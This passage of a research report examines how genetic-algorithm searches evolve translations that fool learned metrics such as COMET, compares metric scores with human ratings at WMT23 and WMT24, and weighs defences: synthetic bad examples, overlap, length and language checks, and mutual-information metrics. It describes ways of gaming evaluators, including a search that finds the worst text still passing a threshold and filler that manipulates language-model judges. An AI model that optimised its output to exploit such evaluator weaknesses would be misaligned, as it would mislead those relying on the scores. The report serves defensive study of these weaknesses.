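The results for individual sentences are also mixed. Compared with the best of the 40, the UniTE score rose for 43% of the sentences, fell for 35% and stayed the same for the rest. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about three times in ten. But Jon and colleagues describe the rise in the average as significant, so the gains were probably larger than the losses. When COMET-20 was the only fitness metric, more sentences got worse (32%) than better (23%).

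The benefit of adding string-based metrics depends on the learned metrics. Before the WMT23 competition, Jon and colleagues ran the search with an equal mix of a reference-based and a reference-free COMET model. They then gave 20% of the weight to BLEU and chrF.

| Fitness | UniTE, 2018 sentences | BLEURT, 2018 | UniTE, 2022 sentences | BLEURT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-20 and COMET-QE-20 | 0.372 | 0.705 | 0.574 | 0.771 |
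| The same with BLEU and chrF | 0.389 | 0.716 | 0.614 | 0.788 |
| COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 | 0.406 | 0.731 | 0.612 | 0.800 |
| The same with BLEU and chrF | 0.393 | 0.730 | 0.603 | 0.798 |

BLEU and chrF helped the 2020 models on both test sets and slightly hurt the 2022 models. With better learned metrics, the string-based ones seem to have blocked more good edits than bad ones.

### What human raters thought of the evolved translations

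All of these comparisons use one metric to evaluate another. The WMT23 competition allowed a comparison by human evaluators, because Charles University entered both its ordinary translations and the versions the genetic algorithm produced from them.

The university had two ordinary English-to-Czech systems. CUNI-Transformer translates one sentence at a time, and CUNI-DocTransformer translates several consecutive sentences together. The evolved entry, CUNI-GA, started from 28 candidates per sentence, drawn from both systems. Its fitness function weighted COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 at 0.4 each and BLEU and chrF at 0.1 each. Jon and colleagues later concluded that using only the two learned metrics would have been better, but they didn't have the full results by the deadline.

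Bilingual raters saw the source and scored each translation from 0 to 100 in the context of its document. Each system received about 1,600 ratings. Charles University supplied the raters for English to Czech, but the interface hid the systems' names.

| Language pair | System | COMET-22 | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | CUNI-Transformer | 87.2 | 77.4 |
| | CUNI-DocTransformer | 88.3 | 79.4 |
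| | CUNI-GA | 90.8 | 80.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 89.4 | 81.8 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | CUNI-Transformer | 88.0 | 81.8 |
| | CUNI-GA | 90.9 | 82.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 90.8 | 83.6 |

In English to Czech, the raters scored the evolved entry, CUNI-GA, 1.0 point higher than the document-level system and 3.0 points higher than the sentence-level one. The organisers' significance test gave p < 0.001 for both differences, but it gave the same result for CUNI-GA against a commercial system with practically the same average, 80.3. The test compares the whole distribution of ratings, so a significant result doesn't establish that the averages differ. In Czech to Ukrainian, the evolved entry's lead of 0.6 points was not significant.

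The search at least did no visible harm to average quality. But COMET-22 ranked CUNI-GA above GPT-4 in both language pairs, while human raters gave GPT-4 the higher average in both. The difference in human ratings was significant only for Czech to Ukrainian.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the gain came from selecting translations or editing them. The search created 21.7% of the English-to-Czech sentences and selected the rest from the 28 candidates. If the new sentences accounted for the whole one-point gain over the document-level system, they would have to be 4.6 points better on average. But the gain would be about the same if the new sentences were five points worse and the selected ones 2.7 points better. Testing an entry that only selected from the candidates would have settled the question, and reporting separate averages for the selected and new sentences might have too.

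In 2024 the university again entered an evolved system, CUNI-GA. *CUNI at WMT24 General Translation Task* (Hrabal, Jon and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness function of five metrics, including two versions of CometKiwi, and a starting population taken only from CUNI-Transformer. According to the *Preliminary WMT24 Ranking of General MT Systems and LLMs* (2024), the search raised the CometKiwi score from 0.614 to 0.726. The score on MetricX, which was not in the fitness function, improved from 4.3 to 3.7 (lower is better). Claude 3.5 scored lower than CUNI-GA on CometKiwi, at 0.693, but much better on MetricX, at 2.4. Much of the CometKiwi gain was therefore probably specific to that metric. The organisers had people rate CUNI-GA but not CUNI-Transformer, so the 2023 human comparison was not repeated.

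### Training on bad translations

Ordinary translation systems rarely produce the worst kinds of text, so a metric's training data contains few examples of them. Developers can add synthetic failures. For example, they can pair a source sentence with the translation of a different sentence, which is fluent but unrelated, or cut off the end of a good translation. They assign these examples bad scores, and training on them lowers the metric's predictions for similar texts.

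Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) added such examples to both stages of training for MetricX-24. The new metric agreed with the WMT23 error annotations significantly better than its predecessor, and also improved on a set of synthetic failures the team had built. The second result shows that the metric learned to recognise the kinds of failure the team had in mind, but it is weaker evidence about kinds they hadn't thought of.

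MetricX-25 keeps a small proportion of these synthetic examples. Juraska and colleagues list translations that add or omit content, fluent but unrelated translations, and translations with missing punctuation. Many of the examples have a score of 25, the worst on the scale. The list matches several known weaknesses of COMET-QE-20, which scored some unrelated messages above real translations. Translations evolved to score well on it also usually lost their full stops. MetricX-25 also has a new underlying language model and training schedule, so its better agreement with people on individual segments is weak evidence of the synthetic examples' effect.

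Such training doesn't cover every weakness. MetricX-24-XXL still failed some of the tests in which Kim and colleagues changed names. xCOMET, the other recent family of learned metrics, gave high scores to empty translations.

Jon and Bojar suggested in 2023 that evolved translations could serve as negative training examples. In 2024, they released evolved translations as test sets, with code that converts any parallel data into a similar set. No published metric appears to have been trained on these translations.

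One obstacle to training a metric on evolved translations is that each one needs a quality score, which the search doesn't supply. Giving them all the worst score would be wrong for most of the set evolved against COMET-22 without control metrics, because only about a quarter of the results that people read had serious new errors. A low score would be safer for the results with the largest control weight, but most of those didn't fool COMET-22, so they are less useful for training. The most useful examples are bad translations that the metric scores highly, and people have to read the translations to find them.

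The search is also slow. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET-20 with 61,000 altered translations, which a program can produce almost instantly. Evolving that many at 24 minutes per sentence, half the time of the slowest search in 2023, would take one graphics card almost three years.

Retraining a metric may not stop the next attack, even with a large training set. The search finds texts that the current metric overrates, and training lowers the scores of those texts and similar ones. But the retrained metric has errors elsewhere, and a new search can exploit them by finding texts that the first metric's scores would not have led to. For example, Amrhein and Sennrich's retraining made the metric penalize errors in numbers more heavily but untranslated sentences less.

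Evolved translations built from a large wordlist are full of rare words, so a metric trained on them could learn to penalise rare words instead of errors. It would then underrate correct translations that contain unusual names. Adding good translations with rare names to the training data would reduce this risk.

A more thorough defence would repeat the attack after each repair. The developer would search for translations that fool the current metric, have people rate them, retrain the metric on those ratings, and search again with the same budget. A fall in the share of sentences on which the search succeeds would show progress. The old evolved translations can't be reused for this test because the metric has been trained on them.

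Better metrics also help only the people who switch to them. Hrabal and colleagues trained another of their 2024 systems on pairs of preferred and rejected translations chosen by a reference-free COMET model from 2020. For each sentence, the model ranked two machine translations and the human translation from the training corpus, and it ranked the human translation last more often than either machine translation. Some of those human translations may have been poor. Hrabal and colleagues used the 2020 model because the software for giving it the preceding sentences didn't support newer models, and they warn that their system may have overfitted to the older one.

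### Cheap checks beside the score

Some adversarial text is easy to reject without a better metric. A developer can measure its overlap with a reference using BLEU or chrF, compare its length with the source's, and run a language identifier, a program that guesses a text's language. The table gives each check's likely result for known kinds of overrated text. The entries are judgments based on published examples, since no study appears to have run all three checks on all of them.

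| Text | Metric that overrates it | Overlap check | Length check | Language check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented names and rare words | COMET-QE-20 | often catches it | misses it | mostly misses it |
| One wrong name | COMET-22 | mostly misses it | misses it | misses it |
| One wrong year | COMET-20 | misses it | misses it | misses it |
| Nonsense around phrases from the reference | BLEU | misses it | misses it | mostly misses it |
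| Repeated hotel review | BLEURT | catches it | depends on the source | misses it |
| Hub text in mixed scripts | COMET-22 | catches it | depends on the source | catches it |
| Copy of the source | COMET-22, xCOMET | catches it | misses it | catches it |
| Empty translation | COMET-22, xCOMET | catches it | catches it | not applicable |

Limiting length is a poor defence against the genetic algorithm. It expanded "Model was killed by chef" from five words to only seven, and it replaced an 11-word sentence with a 13-word string of obscure words that fooled BLEURT. A limit tight enough to reject these outputs would also reject many good translations.

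Checking overlap with the reference catches the most, but it works best when the damage is severe. The search against COMET-QE-20 cut BLEU from 30.1 to 13.2, which any sensible check would detect. In the 2024 search against COMET-22 without controls, average BLEU rose despite the new errors, so a BLEU check would have passed these translations on average. Measuring overlap also requires a reference, which a developer filtering training data usually doesn't have. The other two checks need only the source and the candidate.

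A language identifier can wrongly flag a correct translation that keeps a foreign title, a quotation or a piece of code. MetricX-25 instead includes the source and target languages in the metric's input, along with the dialect where the data specifies one. Juraska and colleagues added these labels to help the metric recognise when untranslated text is appropriate.

None of the three checks reliably catches a wrong name or year, the errors a working translation system is most likely to make. A program that compares numbers, like the one Amrhein and Sennrich used, would find many wrong years, but somebody has to check what it flags. Counting repeated outputs is an even simpler way to catch universal texts such as the hotel review.

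How a developer uses the checks also matters. If BLEU is one term in a sum, a large gain on a learned metric can make up for a very low BLEU score. Requiring a minimum BLEU score prevents this trade-off. But a search that includes the minimum in its objective will look for the worst text that still passes, and BLEU can overrate nonsense built around a few copied phrases. Checks therefore work best against text that was optimised without them.

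### Agreement with people and resistance to gaming

*Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties that developers often treat as one. A metric is statistically aligned if its scores correlate with human ratings of ordinary text. It is strategically aligned if changes that add no relevant information cannot raise a text's score, and removing information lowers it.

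They test the first property with a rank correlation. For the second, they apply six kinds of degradation, such as deleting every other sentence or reversing the verdict, and six kinds of manipulation, such as adding empty filler or rewriting claims in more extreme terms. For each kind of change they calculate the average effect on the score over n texts:

Δ = (1/n) · Σ (score after the change − score before)

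A metric passes a degradation test if Δ is significantly below zero, and a manipulation test if Δ is not significantly above zero.

Xu and colleagues found that a language model judge had the strongest correlation with human ratings across peer review, summarisation and question answering, but was vulnerable to manipulation. Metrics based on mutual information were harder to manipulate. The study did not test translation, but its result is a reason for caution there, because language model judges now lead the rankings of translation metrics due to their agreement with people.

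Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells us about another. With X as the candidate and Y as the reference, the standard version is

I(X; Y) = E[log (p(Y | X) / p(Y))]

The fraction compares the reference's probability given the candidate with its probability before the candidate is known. If a system produces the same hotel review for every source, knowing the candidate doesn't change the reference's probability, so the fraction is 1 and its logarithm is 0.

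Some of these metrics approximate the idea by also comparing the candidate with an unrelated reference and rewarding only the difference. This would be a strong defence against hub texts, because any fixed text scores zero on average if the metric subtracts the text's score with a randomly chosen source and reference from the same test set. Real translations would keep a clear margin, since on COMET-22 even M2M100's translations score well above good translations paired with the wrong reference. The subtraction would be much less effective against "Prince Pippo", because that sentence still resembles its own reference far more than it resembles other references.

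The theoretical case for mutual information rests on the data-processing inequality. If someone produces a new text X′ from X without any further access to Y, then

I(X′; Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Rewriting a candidate blindly therefore can't increase the information it shares with the reference. This guarantee doesn't cover Jon and Bojar's searches for adversarial translations. With a reference-based metric, each generation's scores give the search information about the human reference. Reference-free scores do this indirectly, because they depend on the source, which also carries information about the reference. The guarantee would cover a search that used neither the reference nor the source, but only if the metric measured mutual information exactly. Real metrics estimate it with a language model, and a search can exploit errors in the estimate.

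The manipulation tests also have limits. A significant rise in score is harder to detect in a small sample, so a metric can pass because there is too little data. A metric can also pass when some translations gain, because the test uses the average. If adding filler lowers the score of 90 translations by 0.02 and raises the score of 10 by 0.10, the average change is −0.008, and the metric passes. A system that tries the filler on every translation and keeps it only where the score rises would still get higher scores on 10 of the 100. The genetic algorithm selects this way in every generation, so testing a metric's resistance to it requires measuring the best score a search can reach as well as the average effect of a fixed change.
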